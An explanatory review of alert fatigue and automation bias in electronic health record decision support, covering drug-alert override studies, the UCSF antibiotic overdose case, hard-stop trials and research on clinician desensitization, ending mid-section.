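# Alert fatigue in electronic health records and the effect of AI recommendations on clinicians' attention

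## Alerts in health records and two ways attention can fail

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that clinicians use to read and write patients' notes, orders and results. Most EHRs include clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they work. Its most familiar form is the alert, a message that appears when a patient's record or a new order meets some condition. For example, a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy will usually see an alert.

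Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians become less likely to respond appropriately to alerts because they receive too many of them, or too many irrelevant ones. Hospitals are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) that predicts illness, comments on notes or reads scans. Clinicians using these systems may still ignore good advice because they receive too much advice, and they may also accept bad advice because the system is usually right.

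### What sets off an alert

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, define a decision support alert as a message that software generates from a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model. They distinguish it from a bedside monitor's alarm, which a device generates from the patient's measured state or a fault in its own sensor. Clinicians sometimes call both "alarms". According to a measurement guide from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), alerts in the record typically appear when someone enters an order or opens a patient's file. They warn of a hazard or suggest a step that a practice guideline recommends.

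The oldest trigger is a fixed rule. People write the condition in advance (if the new order is for drug A and the medication list contains drug B, show the warning), and anyone can inspect it afterwards. But rules fire on what the record contains, which may be a poor fit for the current situation. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists examples from one hospital system. A reminder to verify a newly admitted patient's home medicines also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the same record. A prompt about suicide risk relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than the reason for the current admission.

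A statistical prediction comes from a model that learns from data, instead of from a condition someone wrote by hand. *Decision support interventions*, from ONC, the US regulator of health software, defines predictive decision support as technology whose models "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The model computes a probability for each patient, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which an alert appears, which largely determines how many alerts clinicians get.

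The newest trigger is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. ONC's wording is broad enough to cover LLMs, but in practice they differ from fixed rules. A rule about two drugs can only warn about those two drugs, while an LLM can read a free-text note and comment on anything in it, from a missing test to a doubtful diagnosis, and give its reasons in fluent prose.

Most research on how clinicians use decision support concerns systems built on fixed rules. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 hospital studies published from 2007 to January 2024. Forty-five evaluated systems based on rules or guidelines, 13 evaluated AI or machine learning, two evaluated a mix of these approaches, and the rest did not give enough detail to tell.

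### Interrupting the clinician or leaving a sign

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until they answer or dismiss it. A passive display, such as an icon or a line of text in the record, lets them carry on without clicking anything.

Clinicians can be much more likely to act on a pop-up alert than on an icon. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, ran a randomized trial in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A statistical model used diagnoses, medications, previous visits and demographic data to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The team had already tested the model in shadow mode, running it on real patients but hiding its output from clinicians. In the trial, when the estimate reached 2%, the software randomly assigned the visit to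 show either a pop-up window at the start along with an icon in the patient's summary panel, or just the icon, which opened the same window when the clinician hovered over it. Clinicians chose to screen the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 visits with only the icon (4%).

These results are good reason not to expect much of icons, but they overstate the benefit of interrupting clinicians because they count clicks on a decision to screen, not completed assessments. The patients' notes contained a risk assessment for 63 of the 121 clicks in the pop-up group and 11 of the 12 in the icon group. Clinicians documented an assessment at 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon, compared with 8% of comparable visits at the same clinics a year earlier.

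The pop-ups interrupted clinicians 289 times, for patients whose average predicted risk was about 3.4%. The model's estimates implied about 20 suicide attempts across the two groups within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found none in the records, so either the model's estimates were too high for these clinics or some attempts were missing from the hospital's records. The trial also lasted only six months, and pop-ups appeared at about one visit in 27. Clinicians who face pop-ups for a dozen conditions over several years may well respond less.

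### Why a good model can produce mostly wrong alerts

When a condition is rare, even an accurate model raises more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly leaves unflagged, is 90%. It then flags 16 of the 20 sick patients. It also flags a tenth of the 980 healthy ones, which is 98 people. Clinicians receive 114 alerts and 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 14%. In general terms:

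positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The result depends heavily on specificity and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

| Patients with the condition, per 1,000 | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct | Sick patients missed | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
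| 20 | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 98% | 16 | about 20 | 45% | 4 | 99.6% |
| 200 | 90% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 | 94.7% |

*Sensitivity is 80% throughout.*

The same model can therefore be useful on a ward full of very sick patients and a nuisance in a general clinic. An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. If 2% of patients have the illness and 14% of alerts are right, an alert raises a patient's probability of illness from 2% to 14%. Checking about seven patients to find one who is ill may be worthwhile if the check is quick and the disease is deadly.

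The column on silences matters just as much. In the first example, the absence of an alert is correct 99.5% of the time, yet the model does not flag a fifth of the sick patients. Clinicians would have good reason to doubt the model's alerts and to trust the absence of one, but both habits would eventually harm a patient.

### Measuring alert fatigue

AHRQ's primer on alert fatigue describes clinicians who become desensitized to warnings and so ignore them or respond badly. It adds that the vast majority of alerts from order-entry systems are clinically inconsequential, and that clinicians should usually ignore them. The harm comes when they also ignore critical alerts. Alert fatigue is hard to measure because most of the behaviour that looks like fatigue is correct.

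Definitions of alert fatigue also differ on whether responsiveness must decline over time. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote one that requires "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure. Under that definition, a doctor who dismissed every alert from the first day on the job would not have alert fatigue, because their responsiveness never declined.

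The field is far from a common measure of alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for one in systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians and other providers, assuming that reviews would have to state how they defined fatigue. Only one of the 22 reviews they included did, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts fired, and ten reported override rates, meaning how often clinicians continued with an action despite an alert. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

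Even a high override rate cannot by itself show alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) point out in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that many overrides are based on clinical knowledge that is not in the record's structured fields. For instance, the doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years without trouble. The log shows the same click whether the doctor overrode the alert for that reason or without reading it.

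Acceptance figures mislead in the opposite direction. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park and colleagues (2022) found that many physicians who had apparently accepted a drug alert later ordered the same drug again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), an emergency department study, proposes using eye trackers to establish whether the physician paid attention to the alert at all.

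The pattern of overrides across alert types is more informative than their number. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which override rates differed a good deal between types. Drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though other alerts were overridden more often. If tired clinicians were dismissing everything, override rates should be similar for every type, and the most relevant type would have the most inappropriate overrides. Clinicians in this study seemed instead to underrate one kind of warning, either because they misjudged it or because it was poorly designed. A hospital might address indiscriminate dismissal by cutting the number of warnings. If clinicians are underrating a warning, it might do better to display the severity more clearly, since cutting warnings could remove some that patients need.

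Like click counts, clinicians' own reports can be a misleading measure of alert fatigue. One participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because the alerts were too poor for anyone to rely on, which may be a severe case of fatigue by the definition at the start. People within a hospital may also disagree about what makes an alert successful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), administrators called an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events, while the clinicians who received it wanted it to change treatment and improve outcomes.

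Ray and colleagues propose their own measure, which is a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences on clinicians' engagement. They require a sustained fall because workload varies with the season, and because overload and distrust presumably take time to build up. They call the measure hypothetical, and nobody has validated it yet.

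The measure has at least two difficulties. First, many hospitals have had alerts for years and cannot recover a baseline from before any damage occurred. Second, if "appropriate" includes correct overrides, a clinician who handles all 114 alerts above perfectly scores 100%, while one who dismisses them all without reading them still scores 86%, because 98 were false. The 14-point drop would look modest even though the second clinician had missed all 16 true alerts. Researchers who use the measure would need to report responses to true and false alerts separately.

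Timing is also an obstacle. In the studies that Newton and colleagues reviewed, nearly half of the data collection points fell within six months of a system's introduction, which is early to look for a lasting decline.

### Compliance, reliance and two kinds of error

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automation, distinguished two responses to warning systems in other fields that are often both called "trust." Compliance is acting when the system warns, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance because users who have seen a system miss something start checking for themselves. The same review describes evidence that alarms correct less than 75% of the time also affect reliance, with users spending excessive time monitoring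 the system. Both models for the rare condition in the table fall far below 75%.

Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues (2009), in *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, brought these ideas into medicine with data from a large reminder system for patients with cardiovascular disease. They added two further responses: spillover, where physicians take a needed action although no reminder appeared, and reactance, where a reminder makes them less likely to act. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, restate the measure of compliance as a comparison of probabilities:

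P(action | action needed, system present) > P(action | action needed, no system)

If the inequality is reversed, the result is reactance. In either case, the calculation requires data on what clinicians would have done without the system, which an alert log cannot provide. Vashitz and colleagues found evidence of compliance among the physicians but none of reliance.

A laboratory experiment can compare how the same person makes decisions with and without an automated aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), participants first worked unaided. The researchers then calculated how far an automated system's warnings and all-clear signals shifted each participant's threshold for acting.

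Too little compliance with correct alerts is the failure that alert fatigue describes. Too much compliance or reliance is the opposite failure, automation bias: giving automated advice more weight than it deserves. A related term, automation complacency, means checking a system less closely because it has usually been right. Automation bias produces errors of two kinds. In an error of commission, the clinician follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, the clinician overlooks a problem because no alert pointed to it. (Medical writing also uses these words for clinicians' own mistakes with no computer involved. A primer from AHRQ calls an excessive dose an error of commission and a forgotten preventive drug an error of omission.)

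Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, deliberately produced both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. One medicine on each list was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave a correct alert. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew they would get no alerts. They could consult a drug reference throughout, and were told in the instructions that the alerts were occasionally wrong.

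Without alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8%, but when the software missed the danger, the same students prescribed the medicine in 78% of cases. False warnings had an even larger effect, raising the share of cases in which students withheld the safe medicine from 7% to 64%. The study used students in a simulation, and the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the design isolates the harm of wrong advice by comparing it with no advice.

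### What it would mean for AI to make things worse

To show that AI makes clinicians ignore good advice, a study would have to find that they act on a smaller share of correct, important alerts once AI is added. A high override rate for the AI's alerts would not be enough, since most of those alerts may be wrong. Better evidence would compare clinicians with and without the AI over many months and have reviewers judge which alerts deserved a response. The comparison would also need to include the older alerts, because Légat and colleagues note that fatigue from one type of alert may reduce responses to other types. A new sepsis warning with an excellent response rate could still do harm by making doctors careless about drug allergy alerts. AI could also help. The American College of Physicians, in *Lessening EHR burden through alert, message settings* (2025), suggests that AI might find less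 intrusive ways to avert the same harms, and a model that replaced a hundred crude rules with ten good alerts would probably relieve fatigue.

AI leads clinicians to accept bad advice if they make more mistakes when it is wrong or silent than they would have made in the same cases without it. Average accuracy cannot show whether this happens, because a system can improve the average while making its own errors harder to catch. The average still matters for deciding whether to use the system. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the alerts would have had to be right for about two in three patients before the students did better with them than without, if prescribing a dangerous medicine and withholding a safe one are counted as equally bad. Hospitals should not use this figure as a standard for acceptable accuracy, because real consequences are seldom equal and people may rely more on a system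 that makes fewer errors.

The students' errors also make it harder to blame AI in particular for automation bias, because ordinary pop-up warnings misled them without machine learning or fluent explanations. To show that AI makes the bias worse, researchers would have to compare it with older decision support that gives the same wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that generative models' confident prose makes clinicians more likely to accept errors, but found no study that had tested this directly.

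## Drug safety warnings and how often they are overridden

Researchers first counted alert overrides on a large scale for warnings about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Fixed rules triggered nearly all of these warnings, so the overrides show how clinicians responded to computer advice before hospitals added AI.

### From the order to the warning

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe how interaction warnings worked at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's active medication list, using about 5,000 rules on interacting drug pairs. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the two drugs before going on. If it was likely to cause serious injury, a window showed the interaction and a recommended action,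 and the doctor could either cancel the order or override the alert. Less serious interactions appeared in a passive display.

A doctor who overrode the middle kind of alert had to pick a reason from a list: they would monitor the patient as recommended, they would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other". In a hospital, a pharmacist usually checks the order before a nurse gives the drug, and may see the same warning.

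Hospitals commonly license their rules from specialist companies. The Harvard practices did too, but a local committee reviewed the rules and changed them over the years to produce fewer false alarms. A hospital that skips this work uses a list meant for every kind of patient and prescriber. Experts quoted in KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* attribute the excessive number of messages to too much caution. The companies probably have an incentive to be cautious, because they may be blamed for an injury if they leave out a real interaction, while a needless warning does them no harm and takes the doctor a few seconds.

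The rules also use little information about the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and collected doctors' reasons for overriding them. Some doctors said that the medication list was out of date, or that the interaction was unlikely because of how the patient would take the drug. Others received dose warnings that depended on the patient's weight, which the record did not contain. Duplicate-drug warnings appeared when a doctor was switching a patient from one drug to another or needed two strengths of the same drug.

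The rate of warnings varies widely between hospitals. Physicians in the Seoul emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* received about 14 alerts per 100 orders. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 38 alerts per 100 drugs ordered for outpatients and 323 per 100 for inpatients.

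### The override record

Articles on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, but writers often credit it to others. KFF Health News, for example, attributes it to Shobha Phansalkar, a Harvard researcher. The two figures are the lowest and highest results, so they do not show the override rate at a typical hospital.

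Poly and colleagues found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in studies published up to 2019. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of their studies used data from before 2006 and the two reviews may include some of the same studies.

Individual studies are easier to interpret because they state what they counted. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a Japanese university hospital where doctors had to obtain a password to override the most serious warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted a year of interaction alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina.

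| Study | Setting | Kind of alert | Number of alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | US primary care, 2009–2011 | Interactions | 24,849 | 60% |
| Nasuhara and colleagues | Japanese university hospital, 2011–2012 | Contraindicated drug pairs, password needed | 170 | 65% |
| *Alert Override Patterns* | Seoul emergency department, 2016–2017 | Ten kinds, shown as text in the order screen | 102,887 | 64% |
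| Alanazi and colleagues | Hospital in Medina, 2020 | Interactions | 7,098 | 92% |
| *Retrospective descriptive assessment* | Two Saudi hospitals | All medication alerts | 4,446,730 | 95% |

The lower rates may partly reflect better design. The Harvard practices had pruned their rules, the Japanese hospital required a password only for serious warnings, and the Seoul department avoided pop-ups. The way researchers count overrides can affect the reported rate as much as the design of the alerts does.

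Park and colleagues studied the same Seoul department. They read the patient records for 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. They also counted a repeat of the same order within 48 hours as an override, and found 355 overrides among the 382 alerts. At least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts were therefore overrides. The sample covered 20 kinds of alert that physicians often overrode, so the correction would probably be smaller for other alerts. Still, a rate of 64% taken from a log may be far too low.

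The Japanese hospital's log contained 1,449 alerts. Many arose because a doctor had entered the same order several times in a day, either while learning how the password worked or after stopping to think. Merging these repeats left 531 alerts. Merging alerts for the same patient, doctor and drug pair across visits then left 170, and the 65% figure applies to those 170.

### Judging whether an override was right

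Because an override can be right or wrong, researchers read patients' charts to judge it. A group of pharmacists and physicians, sometimes with nurses, agrees on criteria based on guidelines and earlier studies, then decides whether the doctor had an acceptable reason for each override. Poly and colleagues give the range of results for each type of alert:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
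|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors who override allergy warnings usually have good reason. The patient may have taken the drug before without a reaction, or the recorded allergy may be wrong. In several studies, overrides of warnings about kidney function and older patients seem to be justified much less often. Poly and colleagues suggest revising the alerts that doctors are usually right to override, including those for allergies and duplicate drugs.

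A hospital should check its own overrides before doing this, because an allergy warning that doctors can safely ignore in one hospital may protect patients in another. In the two Saudi hospitals, reviewers assessed 307 alerts and found that allergy warnings were the type doctors most often overrode wrongly.

The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate varies so widely between studies that an average would mean little. Two studies in the review looked at outpatients from 2009 to 2011. In one, 12% of interaction overrides were judged appropriate, compared with 68% in the other, by Slight and colleagues. Karen Nanji led the first study and coauthored the second, so it is hard to attribute the gap to rival schools of thought. Differences in samples and criteria probably explain much of it.

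Slight and colleagues took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides from each, 496 in total. A physician and a pharmacist judged 338 appropriate and 158 inappropriate. Of the inappropriate overrides, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of a dangerous excess of serotonin, and 26 of harmful effects on the heart. The sample excluded clinicians who override less often, who might have done better. However, the practices had already removed many needless warnings, and about a third of the sampled overrides were still inappropriate.

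The study also checked whether clinicians had done what they promised. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (36%). Clinicians kept 21 of their 35 promises to adjust the dose. Overall, they followed through in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. So only 43% of the 496 overrides were both medically acceptable and backed by the action or circumstances that justified them.

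This is a concern for studies that take doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts at face value. In about 60% of overrides in Medina, doctors said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose. Alanazi and colleagues took this to mean that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences, but did not report whether the monitoring or dose changes happened.

Park and colleagues judged whether each alert was clinically relevant and whether the physician responded appropriately. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7%) were relevant. Physicians responded appropriately to 353 alerts (92%), mostly by ignoring warnings that did not apply. This overall rate obscures how they handled the relevant alerts, since they acted properly on only 13 of the 28 and wrongly overrode the other 15.

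The exact share is uncertain, since only 28 alerts were relevant and all of them came from a set chosen because physicians often overrode them. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. The Seoul system did not ask physicians for a reason, so reviewers had to infer one from the chart. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, kappa was between 0.79 and 0.97. Reviewers who share detailed criteria can agree almost perfectly, although this does not show that the criteria are right.

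### Harm after a wrong override

An inappropriate override puts a patient at risk, but most risky prescriptions do not end in injury. Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues evaluated adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug. According to the review, these events increased after inappropriate overrides in all five.

Three of the five studies took place in intensive care, where patients receive many drugs and are less able to recover if one harms them. These patients may also suffer more injuries for other reasons, so comparing right and wrong overrides can exaggerate the effect of the override. The evidence supports the view that wrong overrides hurt some patients, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many patients a typical hospital injures this way.

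Nasuhara and colleagues searched the records of patients whose doctors had overridden a warning about a contraindicated drug pair and found no harm up to 28 months after the prescription. But the study covered only 111 overrides. If 1% of such overrides led to injury, a sample of that size would still contain no injuries about a third of the time. The doctors had also contacted a pharmacist before going ahead, unlike doctors who dismiss a warning without reading it.

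### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times the correct dose of an antibiotic after two of them dismissed alerts about the dose. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the hospital, describes the case in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* and interviewed the nurse involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

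A boy with a rare genetic disease that affects the immune system was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra twice a day to prevent infections. According to Herstek and Shelov (2021), in *Technology and Health Care Improvement*, the doctor's first order was correct, but the software had calculated the dose too precisely. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call and ask her to re-enter the dose as a rounded figure.

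She typed 160, meaning 160 milligrams, or one tablet. The screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that the system kept whichever unit the previous order had used. The software multiplied 160 milligrams by the boy's weight and arrived at 38½ tablets. (Because one tablet contains 160 milligrams, the number of tablets was the same as his weight in kilograms.)

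The doctor clicked out of an alert warning of a 39-fold overdose, and the pharmacist did the same with a second alert. Wachter says this looks careless to outsiders until they hear how many alerts the staff received. In one month, the hospital's doctors got 30,000 and its pharmacists 160,000. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports from a talk by Wachter that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy.

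A robot prepared the order, and the tablets reached the ward in sealed, barcoded packets. The nurse was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the computer confirmed the number of tablets. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he may not have found the number strange, and he swallowed them all.

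He later became anxious and slightly confused, and told staff that he felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived after a stay in intensive care.

The doctor and the pharmacist ignored correct warnings, as alert fatigue would predict. The nurse instead trusted the computer too much. She had noticed the problem, but the computer's confirmation that the drug in her hand matched the order helped to overcome her doubts. The barcode scan could not show whether the order itself made sense. Cutting the number of alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but it would not have helped the nurse.

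A single case cannot prove that the volume of alerts caused those two clicks. The doctor may have thought the warning was about rounding again, because a pharmacist had just asked her to re-enter the order. The confusing dose screen also contributed, since the overdose would not have been ordered without it. Wachter does not want hospitals to return to paper. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

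### Making a warning harder to override

If doctors click past important warnings, a hospital can make those warnings harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, published in 2010. Their alert warned about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (sold as Septra), because the combination can cause serious bleeding.

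The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to a near "hard stop", an alert that blocked the order and that clinicians could usually get past only by calling the pharmacy. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the clinicians wrote about 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, 342 of which triggered the alert system.

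The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened in 111 of 194 cases with the near-hard stop (57%) and in 20 of 148 under usual practice (14%). Few changes to an alert affect prescribing this much. Clinicians who faced the near-hard stop still reordered the drug in the other 83 cases.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two of them waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay as an injury.

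If the first group had behaved like the second, about 85 fewer of its orders would have ended as the researchers wanted, or roughly 21 extra successes for each delayed treatment. Successes and delayed treatments are not directly comparable, because many of the patients would never have bled. Ten minutes is also a short time to wait before concluding that a doctor has given up on an order. Park and colleagues in Seoul kept checking for 48 hours, which is why they found that so many apparent acceptances were overrides. A trial would have to count bleeds as well as delays, and include many more patients, to show whether the near-hard stop did more good than harm.

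The password system in Japan similarly required doctors to take extra steps before prescribing a contraindicated pair of drugs. They had to get that day's password from a pharmacist and enter it with a reason. The hospital required this only for pairs whose official package leaflets warned against using them together. Doctors still prescribed the pair in 111 of 170 cases. The largest group of overrides, 35, involved statins and fibrates, which both change blood fat levels.

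Alert fatigue in the usual sense is an unlikely explanation for these overrides, because doctors had to notice the warning before asking a pharmacist for a password. Nasuhara and colleagues infer that the doctors knew about the danger and decided to accept it. Some of the rules may have been too broad for the patients concerned. But the log recorded only that a pharmacist had issued a password, not whether the doctor and pharmacist had discussed the risk. The doctors gave "other" as their reason for nearly every override, and the researchers suspect they did so out of negligence.

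## Whether repetition, workload or irrelevance makes clinicians stop responding

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. The first is overload, in which clinicians have more alerts and more work than they have time to think about, so they miss warnings they would have acted on with less to do. The second is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect because clinicians have seen it so often, however much time they have. The third is that clinicians may have reasonably judged most alerts to be useless.

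The remedy depends on why clinicians stop responding. If they are overloaded, a hospital can send fewer alerts or lighten their other work. If repetition has desensitized them, it can retire old alerts or change how they look. If the alerts are useless, it needs better rules for triggering them. These causes overlap, since useless alerts add to the workload and are often the ones clinicians see most.

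### Reminders and drug warnings at New York health centres

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013. Over about 431,000 visits, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

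Nobody had validated a way to measure workload or complexity from health records, so the team devised its own. They measured the amount of work by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year, and complexity by the number of alerts per visit and how many other illnesses the patients had. They could not review more than a million alerts by hand to see which were informative, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug warnings.

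The table shows how acceptance of reminders differed between clinicians, after adjustment for the other measures. A ratio of 0.70 means the acceptance rate was 30% lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of acceptance rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Share of repeats five percentage points higher | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
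| One more drug warning per visit | 1.91 | 1.39–2.64 |

The 30% is a relative drop, for example from 20% to 14%. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and a 14% acceptance rate, the average is 0.56. If extra reminders cause the drop, adding a fourth does not increase the number acted on, and patients miss some of the care that the other three would have prompted.

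The causation could also run the other way. A clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders can produce more reminders and more repeats. Repeats also fit more than one explanation. Ancker and colleagues treat them as uninformative alerts that add to overload, but desensitization would predict the same result, because the clinician has seen a repeated alert before.

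The number of visits a clinician had per year made no detectable difference. However, this number mainly reflects how much the clinician worked for this network, and a part-time doctor with few visits may still be rushed while working. The records contained no data on time pressure or interruptions, so the result is good evidence against an effect of annual volume but weak evidence against an effect of being rushed.

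The last row of the table shows that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what a simple overload theory predicts. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as patients who take many drugs. Acceptance of the drug warnings themselves also fell as repeats increased, but it was so low to begin with that the adjusted result was not statistically significant.

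To test desensitization, the team looked at six reminders that the network introduced during the study and tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted them each month. If clinicians became desensitized, acceptance should peak early and then fall. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, and many patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear trend. Six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received about 5,000 alerts a year may have been so desensitized that their acceptance had little room to fall.

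### Following a single alert over time

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find that responses declined. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks while the record prompted them to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, physicians responded to about half of the prompts at first. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks and was 35% in the final week. (Ancker and colleagues describe this as a weekly fall, but a weekly fall of 2.7% would have taken the rate below 20%.) The decline was steeper among community physicians than among university-based ones.

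Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907 prompts, or about five per physician in eight months. That is very little repetition, so desensitization is unlikely to fully explain the fall in responses. The referral rate fell much faster than the response rate, from about 33% to 9%. If both rates are shares of all prompts, roughly two in three responses led to a referral at the start and one in four at the end. Physicians who kept responding but referred fewer people may have run out of suitable patients or lost interest in the trial.

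Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied an alert that was repeated far more often. It was new to a hospital campus in Singapore and warned physicians that a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. It appeared every time a physician opened the patient's record until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it. Over 20 months, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts for only 1,874 patients. They dismissed 91%, most of them in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th.

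Wang and colleagues explain this as habit, which they model with an equation from research on learning:

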